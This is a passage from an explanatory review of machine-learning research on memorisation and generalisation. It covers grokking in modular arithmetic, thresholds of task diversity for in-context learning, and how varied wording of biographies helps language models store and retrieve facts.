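Networks with spare room did not always generalise, even after long training. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, Power and colleagues' networks memorised their training equations but did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. The amount of data also affected how long generalisation took. On a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, when the training set was near the smallest that worked, removing 1% of the training data increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger sets,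 networks tended to improve on training and held-out equations together.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns for modular addition. For addition modulo 113, the method amounts to placing each number a on a circle, at the angle 2πka/113 for some whole number k. Adding b then means rotating by b's angle, and the network can compute the result from sines and cosines:

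cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

The network gives each possible answer c a score that depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With k = 1, the cosine for an answer that is off by one is 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. The network combines several values of k because a wrong answer with a cosine close to 1 for one value usually has a much lower cosine for another.

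Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases, in which the network first memorises the training equations, then gradually forms the circle-based mechanism, and finally removes the memorised answers. The mechanism starts to form well before test accuracy jumps. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised component, which gives wrong answers on new equations. These interfere with the right answers until the general mechanism is strong enough to compete. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to when a network begins to learn the rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since studied how the same features arise from random starting weights in a simpler two-layer network.

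### Why give up a table that fits?

The best-known explanation from that period depends on weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises large parameters. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the full penalty as

cross-entropy loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Even when a network gets every training answer right, it can lower the cross-entropy loss by becoming more confident. This requires higher scores for the right answers, and so usually larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. A mechanism that produces high scores from small parameters is efficient in their sense, and training strengthens it at the expense of a less efficient one.

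A table needs another entry for every new training item, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows. A rule already covers the new items, so its efficiency stays the same. There should then be a critical training set size below which the table is more efficient and above which the rule is. The delay in grokking arises because the table is quicker to learn.

Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which two ready-made mechanisms, one general and one memorising, competed for strength. The test loss fell late when the general mechanism was more efficient but learned more slowly. It fell immediately when both were learned at the same speed, and never fell when the general mechanism was less efficient than the memorising one.

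They also used the theory to predict two behaviours they had not seen reported. First, if a network has learned the rule and training continues on a set well below the critical size, it should go back to memorising. They observed this and called it ungrokking. Nothing in the smaller set contradicts the rule, so the network loses the rule only because it can memorise so few examples with smaller weights than the rule needs. Second, near the critical size, a network should improve late but only partly. They found such networks, including one that reached 83% accuracy on the test equations.

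On this account, a rule can be preferable to memorisation long before the network is full, as long as storing more items takes more resources while the resources needed for the rule stay the same.

But weight decay can't be the only source of such a penalty. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in the division run that improved after almost a million steps. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the data that networks needed compared with most alternatives, but some networks generalised without it. Noise in the training updates also helped.

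The delay is partly a product of the training set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute it to how the training and test losses vary with the overall size of the weights. The training loss falls as the weights get larger and then stays low, while the test loss is low only for weights of intermediate size. A network whose weights are too large can therefore fit its training data first and generalise much later. Using this explanation, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Since the delay can be removed, a network does not have to memorise the training set before it learns the rule.

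### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, varied the size of the network to test whether room to memorise affects when it generalises. Many networks with enough room to hold the table generalised without any delay, although one might expect only networks too small to hold it to do so.

They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime p, using half of the equations. For p = 113 there are 6,328 training equations, and at 6.85 bits per answer, the table of answers takes about 43,300 bits. To compare this with network size, they measured capacity on random data, as Morris and colleagues had done, and found only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their networks had a different design from Morris's, and they used strong weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. At 0.785 bits per parameter,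 storing the table takes about 55,000 parameters. At the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found, it would take only 12,000, so the lower capacity is the more cautious one to use when arguing that a network has room to spare.

Song and Ye explain the results by comparing two times, which they count in epochs, or passes through the training set. The memorising time is how long a network takes to reach 99% accuracy on randomly generated training items that contain as much information as the table. The generalising time is how long it takes to reach 99% accuracy on held-out division equations. If the memorising time is longer, the network should learn the rule before it stores the table.

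The memorising time depends steeply on how much of the network's capacity the table would fill. If f is that fraction, the time is roughly

12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

The formula gives a memorising time of about 3,100 epochs for a network with twice the room it needs to store the table, but only 37 for one with ten times the room. So a network can have space for the table and still be very slow to store it. The generalising time also falls as networks grow, but less steeply. For p = 113, a network with twice the necessary room has about 110,000 parameters, and Song and Ye's fitted formula gives it a generalising time of about 240 epochs. It should therefore learn the rule long before it could store a table of random answers.

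For each prime, they looked for the smallest network that memorised before generalising in all ten of their runs. A network therefore counts as showing "no delay" if at least one of its ten runs generalised without memorising first, even if the others didn't. With p = 107, the table needs about 49,000 parameters, but at least one run still generalised without delay in a network of about 137,000. In a slightly larger network, with 145,000 parameters, all ten runs memorised first.

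Across the ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which consistent grokking began closely followed the size at which the two times were equal, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted. The test is also not fully independent, because Song and Ye took the generalising time and the delay from the same accuracy records. When they changed training settings such as the learning rate, the gap between the two sizes changed, and in many cases they could not determine one of the sizes.

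Some of the smallest networks, which had too little room for the table, neither memorised nor generalised within the training time. But for several primes, including 113, the first networks to reach near-perfect accuracy on both training and held-out equations had slightly fewer parameters than the table would need, so they must have found something more compact. A shortage of room can therefore accompany generalisation, as in the experiment with web text, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

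### A predicted limit on grokking

Song and Ye's formulas also predict that consistent grokking should disappear for larger primes. A larger prime means a larger table, and only a larger network can store it quickly. But larger networks also learn the rule faster. They describe the two times by

generalising time = A × p^(−0.45) × P^(−1.11)

memorising time = B × e^(15.5f)

where P is the number of parameters and A and B are constants. (The second formula comes from a narrower selection of networks than the one above, so its numbers differ.) Beyond a certain prime, the network needed for fast memorising is so large that it learns the rule faster still, and the two curves no longer meet. The formulas put this limit at about p = 168, with an uncertainty range from 149 to 193.

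The trend held when they trained networks on larger primes. At p = 193, 197 and 199, no network size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. There were five exceptions above the predicted limit, three at p = 173 and one each at 181 and 191. The delay also disappeared less clearly than the criterion suggests, because in one network at p = 197, eight of the ten runs still memorised first, though only by an epoch or two.

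Song and Ye tested the explanation further at p = 197 by training on 40%, 30% or 25% of the equations instead of half. Consistent grokking returned in all three cases, this time judged by five runs. It first appeared in smaller networks as the training set shrank, from about 760,000 parameters at 40% to about 110,000 at 25%, as expected if less data makes memorising faster.

Direct measurements of the two times fit the prediction less well. At six primes from 173 to 197, the average times crossed at some network size, although the formulas predicted they would not. Song and Ye describe these cases as failures of extrapolation. They are stronger evidence against the exact limit than against the idea of a race, which depends only on which solution a network reaches first.

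All of these networks trained on one small table many times. The results show that a network can end up using a rule even when it has room to memorise the table, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary pretraining, where a model sees most text only once.

### Models that do not predict the next token

A similar change from memorising to generalising occurs in text diffusion models, which produce text without predicting it from left to right. To train one, researchers replace some of the tokens in a sentence with random ones, and the model learns to restore the originals. It can use the words on both sides of each replaced token. To write new text, it starts from random tokens and revises them in steps.

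Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, trained 162 language diffusion models of three sizes on 0.01% to 100% of a large collection of English sentences. They then changed some of the tokens in sentences and measured how many each model restored. Models trained on very little text restored their training sentences perfectly and failed on unseen ones. As the training set grew, models became worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until the two rates were equal. Larger models needed more data to reach this point, as an explanation based on capacity predicts.

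The sentences that the models wrote from scratch changed in a similar way. Pham and colleagues measured how well GPT-2 Large, an ordinary language model, could predict these sentences. It predicted the output of models trained on very little text well, probably because that output largely duplicated real sentences. It did worse on the output of models trained on somewhat more text, and better again once the models had begun to generalise.

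These measurements have limits. A sentence often has several valid completions, and the test counts all but the original as failures. Restoring a damaged training sentence is also easier than producing it from nothing, so a high rate does not show that a model would recite its training text unprompted. And all the models started from the same random seed, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

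Image models that learn to remove noise from pictures also shift from memorising to generalising as their training sets grow. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, compared the pictures such models generate with the nearest ones in their training sets. The models mostly produced copies when trained on few images and mostly new pictures when trained on many. On small photographs of objects and on pictures of churches, wider networks again needed larger training sets to make this shift. The shift therefore does not require next-token prediction, since it also appears when a network of limited size learns to restore sentences or pictures from a growing set of examples.

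## How many different tasks must a model see before it learns the general method?

A language model sees most of its training text only once, so storing a particular passage rarely helps it. But it could still store the conventions of each kind of text. A new recipe follows the same conventions as thousands of old ones, so the model could recognise a recipe from its first line and predict much of the rest from memory. Stored conventions would not help with a kind of text it had never seen, where it would need a more general method that works out the pattern from the text itself.

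Researchers study the two approaches with artificial tasks. They choose a fixed number of tasks, D, which they call the task diversity, and generate new training sequences from them throughout training. Then they test the network on tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Two ways to predict the next ball

In one experiment in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used urns as tasks, each containing balls of several colours in fixed proportions. A sequence was a series of random draws from one urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. They chose the proportions for D training urns at random, with every mix equally likely. A small transformer then learned to predict each ball in a sequence from the ones before it, without being told which urn the sequence came from.

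The memorising predictor assumes that the urn is one of the D training urns. If s stands for the balls so far, its probability for the next ball is

M(next | s) = Σ P(urn d | s) × P(next | urn d), summed over the D urns

where P(urn d | s) is higher for urns that make the balls so far more probable. The generalising predictor assumes that the urn could have any mix w from the source, so it averages over all possible mixes:

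G(next | s) = ∫ P(w | s) × P(next | w) dw

For urns with m colours, this average has a simple form. If n_k of the first n balls had colour k, the probability that the next ball has colour k is

(n_k + 1)/(n + m)

Suppose the only colours are red and blue, one training urn is 90% red and the other is 10% red, and a sequence begins red, red, blue. The mostly red urn produces these draws with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the mostly blue urn with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The odds are therefore 9 to 1 in favour of the mostly red urn, and the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 on the next draw. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

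If the balls come from one of the two training urns, 0.82 is the right answer. If they come from a new urn with a random mix, 0.60 is right. Each predictor has the lower expected loss on the next ball when its own assumption holds:

| Where the urn comes from | Right probability of red | Loss of memorising predictor (bits) | Loss of generalising predictor (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The two training urns | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
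| The whole source | 0.60 | 1.16 | 0.97 |

The memorising predictor remains inaccurate on a new urn even after many draws. If 60 of the first 100 balls are red, it assigns almost all the probability to the mostly red urn, so it gives the next ball a 0.90 probability of being red. The generalising predictor gives 61/102, or about 0.60.

Both predictors use the context, so both count as in-context learning. A network that predicts better as it sees more balls could be using either, which is why the experimenters have to test it on new urns.

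Training favours the memorising predictor even though every sequence is new. When Wurgaft and colleagues used 4,096 urns, the most they tried, each urn still supplied about 1,600 training sequences. Storing individual sequences has no benefit when each is seen only once, but a network that has memorised the urns has a lower loss on new sequences from them as well as on old ones.

The benefit shrinks as the number of tasks grows. With nine training urns, containing 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% red, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.596 after red, red, blue, almost the same as the generalising predictor. If the urns have more colours, it takes more training urns for the two predictions to get this close, because there are many more possible mixes.

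### The diversity threshold

The best-known evidence that task diversity matters comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Wurgaft and colleagues credit an earlier demonstration, on scrambled images of digits, to Kirsch and colleagues. In the regression experiments, each task is a hidden list of weights. A sequence contains lists of numbers, each followed by an answer, which is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight, plus some noise. The network is trained to predict each answer, with squared error as the penalty.

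The memorising predictor for this problem averages the weights of the D training tasks, counting a task more heavily the better it fits the examples in the sequence. The generalising predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the examples alone, penalising large ones.

Raventós and colleagues held the total number of training sequences at 128 million and varied how many tasks they came from. With up to about 64 tasks, the network's errors on the training tasks closely matched those of the memorising predictor, and it could not solve new tasks. With enough tasks, it could solve new ones, but its predictions were no longer the best possible for the training tasks.

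For a small transformer, they put the threshold at about 2^11.5, or 2,900 tasks. Above it, the network's learning curve resembled that of a network with an unlimited supply of tasks. The curves were similar whether training lasted 500,000 steps or 2 million, which suggested that a network above the threshold would keep the general method however long it trained.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

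Wurgaft and colleagues tried to explain why a network would learn a method with a higher training loss. They trained transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks in three settings: urns, regression and classification. In the classification setting, each sequence contains labelled items and ends with a distorted copy of one of them. The network has to predict the copy's label, and it can either recall the label from training or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. The network learned to predict every element of a sequence only in the urn setting.

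In all three settings, the networks' predictions soon came to lie close to those of the memorising predictor, the generalising predictor or a mixture of the two. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the mixture by a trade-off. The memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complex, because it needs a table of all of them. They describe the balance by

η = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) × log 2

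where N is the number of training steps and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated by compressing a program for each, together with any table it needs. The constants α, β and γ have to be fitted. The weight of the memorising predictor in the mixture is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), so the two have equal weight when η is zero.

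Early in training N is small, so the difference in complexity dominates and favours the generalising predictor. The loss term grows with training and may eventually outweigh the difference in complexity. More tasks make the table longer and the difference in loss smaller, both of which favour the generalising predictor. Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking relies on a similar trade-off.

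The formula fits the networks well. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its three constants on 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time, and kept the rest for testing. Across 72 versions of the experiments, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in regression. Its rank correlation with the networks' predictions was 0.97 for urns, and its average agreement with them was 0.92 for classification.

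This is good evidence that loss and complexity are the right quantities to look at, but the size of a compressed program is only a rough guide to how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn. In three of the classification experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the estimated size of the generalising program by five to get a good fit. They also compared the formula with the networks only on sequences from the training tasks, so they did not test whether it predicts how the networks behave on new tasks.

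Wider networks memorised more at the same task diversity, and the fitted value of β, which controls the penalty for complexity, fell as width increased. The threshold for learning the general method therefore depends on the network as well as the tasks.

### Learned first, lost later

If the loss term keeps growing, a network can learn the general method and later lose it, which researchers call transient generalisation. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this in all three settings at moderate task diversity. The networks first improved on new tasks and then got worse, while their predictions moved towards those of the memorising predictor.

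In grokking, the order is reversed, and networks memorise before they generalise. The general rule in those experiments gave the right answer to every training item, so using it did not raise a network's training loss. The generalising predictor for urns, however, ignores the fact that only D urns occur in training, so a network that has learned it can still lower its loss by memorising those urns.

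The formula also predicts when the loss happens. Setting η to zero gives

N* = ((K_M^β − K_G^β) × log 2/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity would quadruple the time. As the number of tasks grows, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so the general method should last much longer. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to 2 million for 256 urns and to 10 million for 512. The time did rise faster than the number of urns, and the last two transitions they observed came even later than the formula predicts.

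On this view, Raventós and colleagues' threshold may be the number of tasks at which memorising takes longer than anyone has trained a network. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. They measured the distance to both predictors in regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks, which still generalised after 100,000 steps. The networks had moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards the memorising one.

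The correction is sound, but it doesn't show that these networks would eventually memorise. When the learning rate stayed constant, some networks stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it. The formula also allows the general method to last indefinitely, because N* grows without limit as the difference in loss approaches zero.

### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked inside networks to see how they memorise or generalise. The tasks were Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain had ten states and its own table of 100 probabilities. State A might usually lead to C in one chain and to F in another.

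In these experiments, a two-layer transformer soon learned a crude general method, which counts how often each state has occurred in the sequence and ignores the order. What it learned next depended on the number of chains.

With more than about 94 chains, the network suddenly learns a better general method. When the current state is A, a mechanism called an induction head finds the earlier occurrences of A in the sequence and checks what followed them. To do this, the first layer marks each position with the state before it, and the second layer looks for positions marked A. This works for any chain, because the network gets all the information it needs from the sequence.

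With fewer chains, the network moves from the crude method to memorising. It summarises the pairs of neighbouring states in the sequence as a list of numbers, known as a task vector, which identifies the chain. Later parts of the network use this vector to retrieve the chain's probabilities. Gibson and colleagues tested this by inserting the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network's predictions then followed the chain the vector came from.

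Memorising has an advantage here, because a network that has identified the chain from a short sequence can use all 100 probabilities, including those for states that have not yet occurred. An induction head works only if the current state has occurred earlier in the sequence.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold of 94 chains to a race between forming an induction head and memorising the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer when there are more of them. When they slowed the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. Chance also matters near the threshold. With exactly 94 chains, some networks formed an induction head quickly and others had not formed one after 50,000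 steps, though only their random starting points differed.

With somewhat more than 94 chains, the network learned the general method first but later lost the induction head and memorised the chains. The general method lasted longer as the number of chains increased, and the durations fitted a curve that becomes infinite at about 7,000 chains. Above that number, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to keep the general method indefinitely, because it cannot store and retrieve that many chains.

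The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since no training run could directly confirm that a network will never memorise. A second method, based on how the fraction of memorised chains falls as the number of chains grows, puts the limit at about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues found some independent support for the capacity explanation by simplifying the memorising mechanism. When they removed one layer from the part that turns a task vector into probabilities, the limit fell by a factor of ten.

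The two thresholds help to show whether networks generalise because memorising is too slow or because they lack the capacity for it. In this setting, how quickly the network memorises determines whether it learns the better general method, and its capacity appears to determine whether it keeps that method.

### Many tasks of the same kind

A large number of tasks can still cover only a small part of the range of tasks a network might be given. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested this with a regression problem similar to that of Raventós and colleagues. They treated each task's ten weights as a direction, so two tasks 0° apart are identical and two tasks 180° apart give opposite answers to every question.

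They trained each network only on tasks within a certain angle of one fixed direction, and drew a new task for each of about 7.4 million training sequences. When the angle was less than about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the training region but worse outside it, so even millions of tasks did not teach them a fully general method. Above that angle, they did about equally well on tasks in every direction, including those nearly opposite the centre of the region.

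This is generalisation out of distribution, but 120° is a weaker restriction than it sounds, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of any given one. The result is more impressive in three dimensions, where 75% of directions do and the threshold was still about 120°. The threshold rose to about 135° when Goddard and colleagues added noise to the answers. In a problem with a nonlinear rule, it was about 60° or 135°, depending on how they chose the tasks.

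Networks trained on all directions within 45° already did better on distant tasks than an ideal predictor given the exact training region. The ideal predictor gives no weight to tasks outside that region, so it can never identify one correctly. The networks generalised further because they had learned the region's limits only imperfectly.

To separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of their spread, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks within regions of different sizes. Networks trained on few tasks generally failed on new ones, even inside the training region. Those trained on many similar tasks succeeded only inside it. Networks succeeded everywhere only when their training tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

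*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding tasks can make performance worse. The researchers studied a simplified transformer for which they could derive the expected error exactly. In their regression tasks, some weights vary a lot between tasks and others hardly at all. The error depends on how well this variation in training matches that in testing.

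A simple measure of mismatch is the average, across weights, of each weight's variance in testing divided by its variance in training. Suppose two weights have training variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Test tasks with the same variances score 1. If only the first weight varies in testing, with a variance of 2, the score is 0.53. If only the second varies, with the same variance of 2, the score is 10. In an ordinary two-layer transformer, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the error on test tasks. The measure that Letey and colleagues derived, which also accounts for limited training data, had a correlation of 0.99.

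When the test tasks depended mainly on weights that hardly varied in training, the error could rise as the number of training tasks grew. This is probably because the network learns more firmly from more tasks that these weights hardly vary, so it discounts examples that don't fit that pattern. Training on the same kind of tasks as in the test was also not always best. With few training tasks, the simplified transformer did better when those tasks varied mainly in the most important weights, because it could learn those weights well.

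### From artificial tasks to natural text

All of these experiments used artificial data, and their thresholds can't be converted into a number of documents or subjects. Networks trained on 2,900 regression tasks or 7,000 Markov chains were trained on nothing else, and each sequence came from one task, whereas a web page may combine an argument, a quotation and a calculation. No one has a list of the tasks in ordinary text, and rewording one fact many times is a different kind of variety from adding tasks.

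In most of these experiments, every task was also equally common in training, but natural text contains far more of some kinds of document than others. If the trade-off between loss and complexity applies to each kind separately, a model might memorise the conventions of the common kinds and use more general methods for the rest. None of these experiments tested this guess.

It is also unclear what would count as a new task in natural text. In the urn experiments, the researchers know the source of all possible urns, so they can write down the generalising predictor and compare a network with it. Natural text has no such known source. Goddard and colleagues measure the similarity between tasks as an angle, but they note that similarity is hard to define for more general problems.

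The reasoning behind these results applies to language models better than the exact numbers do. A model that never sees the same text twice can still benefit from memorising the sources of its text, as long as those sources recur. A greater variety of sources makes memorising them harder and less useful, but a large corpus of similar documents may provide little variety. Transient generalisation also shows that a model can lose a general method while its training loss keeps improving, but we would need evidence from real language models to know whether this happens in full-scale pretraining.

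Some of the mechanisms also appear in large language models, where researchers first found induction heads and others have reported task vectors. But finding a task vector does not show that a model is memorising. Gibson and colleagues found that task vectors in their simplified network could also predict new chains about as well as the general method, if the task vector was large enough and the training chains were diverse enough.

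## Must a fact appear in varied wording before a model can use it?

A model can reproduce a biography word for word and still fail to answer a question about where its subject was born. The experiments on task diversity changed how many sources the training text came from. Rewording a fact is a smaller change, because only the context around the fact varies. It therefore directly tests whether slightly varied contexts lead a network to store something more useful than the text itself.

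### A hundred thousand invented lives

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The researchers wrote a biography of each person with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The city of work depends on the employer, but they chose the other attributes independently at random, so a network can only store them.

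The researchers trained a small transformer on the biographies by next-token prediction, then on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested it on the same questions about the other half. Its training had included everyone's biography, but no questions about the people in the test.

In the basic version, each person had one biography, and the sentences always came in the same order. The network went through the biographies about 540 times and learned to predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always came directly after the name. It got 33% of those right. A network with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes.

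The results changed when Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---:|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Extra training can't explain the improvement, because the number of training steps was the same throughout. With five biographies per person, the network was trained on each one only about a fifth as often. Variation within each person's text also matters. Results got worse when each person was assigned a single random sentence order, so that the order varied between people but not for any one person.

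### Where the network keeps a fact

To find out what the variation changes, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the network's internal activations. The probes were linear except for a small adjustment to how the network represents its input tokens. They fed biographies to the network, stopped just before each of the six attributes, and tested whether a probe at that point could predict all six, including those still to come.

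In a network trained on fixed biographies, the probe for the employer was only about 2% accurate until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. In a network trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe was 99.9% accurate at the first of the six places tested, when the network had seen little more than the person's name.

A second kind of probe used only the name, without the biography. Its accuracy closely tracked how well the network later answered questions, which makes it much more likely that the network uses the information the probe finds. Fine-tuning on questions seems to work when the network has already attached the answer to the name, because the question supplies only the name.

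The next-token loss doesn't favour attaching facts to names when the biographies are fixed. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, so fewer than 1% of people share both with anyone else. When the network predicts the employer, it has already seen the birth date and city, which identify the person almost as well as the name does. A network that has learned "born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, so works at Meta" can have nearly the same loss as one that has learned "Anya Briar Forger works at Meta", but only the second can answer a question that gives just her name.

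Shuffling the sentences separates a network that relies on the name to predict the employer from one that relies on the birth date. The first predicts correctly in any order, but the second has to guess among 263 companies when the employer sentence comes first, which adds about 8 bits to its loss.

The results for the birth city fit this explanation closely. With one random order per person, the birth city comes first in about 17% of biographies, and the probe could predict it at the first position in 19%. The network had apparently attached the city to the name in only about as many cases as the text required. With five random orders of one wording, the city comes first at least once for about 60% of people, and the probe could predict it for 58%, though it could already predict the employer for 97%. When the five biographies also differed in wording, the probe could predict every attribute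 for nearly everyone, although any given attribute still never comes first for about 40% of people. The network had evidently learned to attach facts to names in general, including facts it never had to predict from the name alone during training.

The network still used other clues where the text allowed it. In another version, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the order of facts within each biography but always put the birth date before the birth city. The probe then predicted the city much more accurately once the network had seen the date.

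### Other people's facts can be enough

A fact does not always need varied wording of its own. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a new network on all the fixed biographies together with questions about half of the people, instead of adding the questions later. The network correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, though its training data contained only one biography of each of those people and no questions about them.

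The network learned in an unusual order. It first learned the facts about the first half of the people from the questions about them, then connected those facts to their biographies. It began to answer questions about the other half only later. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers. The questions made up 80% of the training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

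Training a network on several biographies of some people can improve its answers about people with only one. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and later fine-tuned the network on questions about the celebrities alone. Its accuracy on people with a single, randomly ordered biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In a version with more natural biographies, written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. But the extra text has to be of a similar kind. When they added Wikipedia articles and books instead, the network's English improved, but it still answered the questions poorly.

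One reason may be that the network needs a mechanism for looking up facts, which it can learn from anyone's biography. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on similar biographies with constantly varied wording, then tested them on new sentences about the same people. The networks first learned which answers were common overall. Their performance then stayed level for a long time before they began to learn facts about individuals. This plateau lasted longer when the training data included more people.

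During the plateau, the networks learned attention patterns, which determine how a transformer moves information between positions in the text. An early layer combines the parts of a person's name at the name's last token, and later layers use the result to retrieve what the network has stored about that person. A final step selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. To test whether learning these patterns caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new network with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new network had no plateau.

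The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest this partly explains the celebrity effect. But as soon as the networks learned facts about individuals, they also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people they had never seen.

Varied wording may not help a model use a fact if every version is a statement. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), networks learned invented facts as plain statements and then had to complete prompts in new formats. With statements alone, they retrieved none of the 300 test facts when the prompt was a list. When 5% of the facts, none of them from the test, also appeared as requests, the networks retrieved 38% of the test facts. At 20%, they retrieved 74%. When the researchers replaced the requests with more paraphrased statements, the networks retrieved 0.3%.

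### Rewriting the training text

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite rare but important text before pretraining. The small model need not have learned the facts, since it only has to reword and reorder the text it is given. They argue that waiting until fine-tuning is often too late, because by then the network may have stored the facts in a form it can't use to answer questions.

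Later work on larger models mostly supports rewriting. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had models write their own study material from a set of documents and then trained them on it. Models with 8 billion parameters scored 66% on a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia. The reported gain implies that ordinary fine-tuning on the documents scored about 16%. Lin and colleagues also report that the method works at pretraining scale.

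Repeating the same wording more often is not a substitute for varying it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on a single repeated statement of a new fact. The model could learn to recite the statement, but increasing the training from 24 to 192 steps did not make it better at applying the fact or combining it with others. This result comes from one training run.

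The benefit of paraphrasing also depends on model size. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), paraphrases helped models with at least 7 billion parameters but slightly harmed one with 1 billion. Repeating the original text stopped helping after about 20 exposures and then sharply reduced performance, while the larger models kept improving on paraphrased text until about 40. Batch size matters too. An earlier study with 2,048 sequences per batch found that paraphrasing made models worse at learning facts, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li found large gains with 96.

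*KItCAT* (2026) varies the context without rewriting the text. Its method corrupts some of the input tokens, for example by masking them, while the model learns to predict the text. On questions about the training documents, a model trained this way on the original text scored 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training on nine times as much rephrased text. This fits the explanation from the biographies, because a model can't depend on one particular sequence of earlier words if any of those words may be missing.

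Training a network to fill in hidden words can fail to link a fact to the person it describes. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a network modelled on BERT, which learns this way and can use the text on both sides of a hidden word. It did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on most other attributes, even with varied biographies. They attribute this to the clues that remain visible. If "Bellevue" is hidden in "Bellevue, WA", the state is a strong clue to the city, so the network links the city to the state rather than to the person. Birth months, days and years don't predict each other, so the network is more likely to link them to the name.

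### From A to B, but not back

Even with shuffled sentences, each biography begins with the person's name. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested whether a network trained on such text could identify the person from the facts, for example by naming whoever was born on a given date in Princeton. It succeeded virtually 0% of the time, whatever the model size or training method, unless the training text already put the facts before the name. Linking a fact to a name also does not make the fact available for other uses. For example, a network could give someone's full birth date but struggle to give only the year.

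In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in much larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on facts about fictitious celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Some facts were always worded with the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When given the description in new wording, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time. For facts always worded with the name first, it produced the right description 50% of the time.

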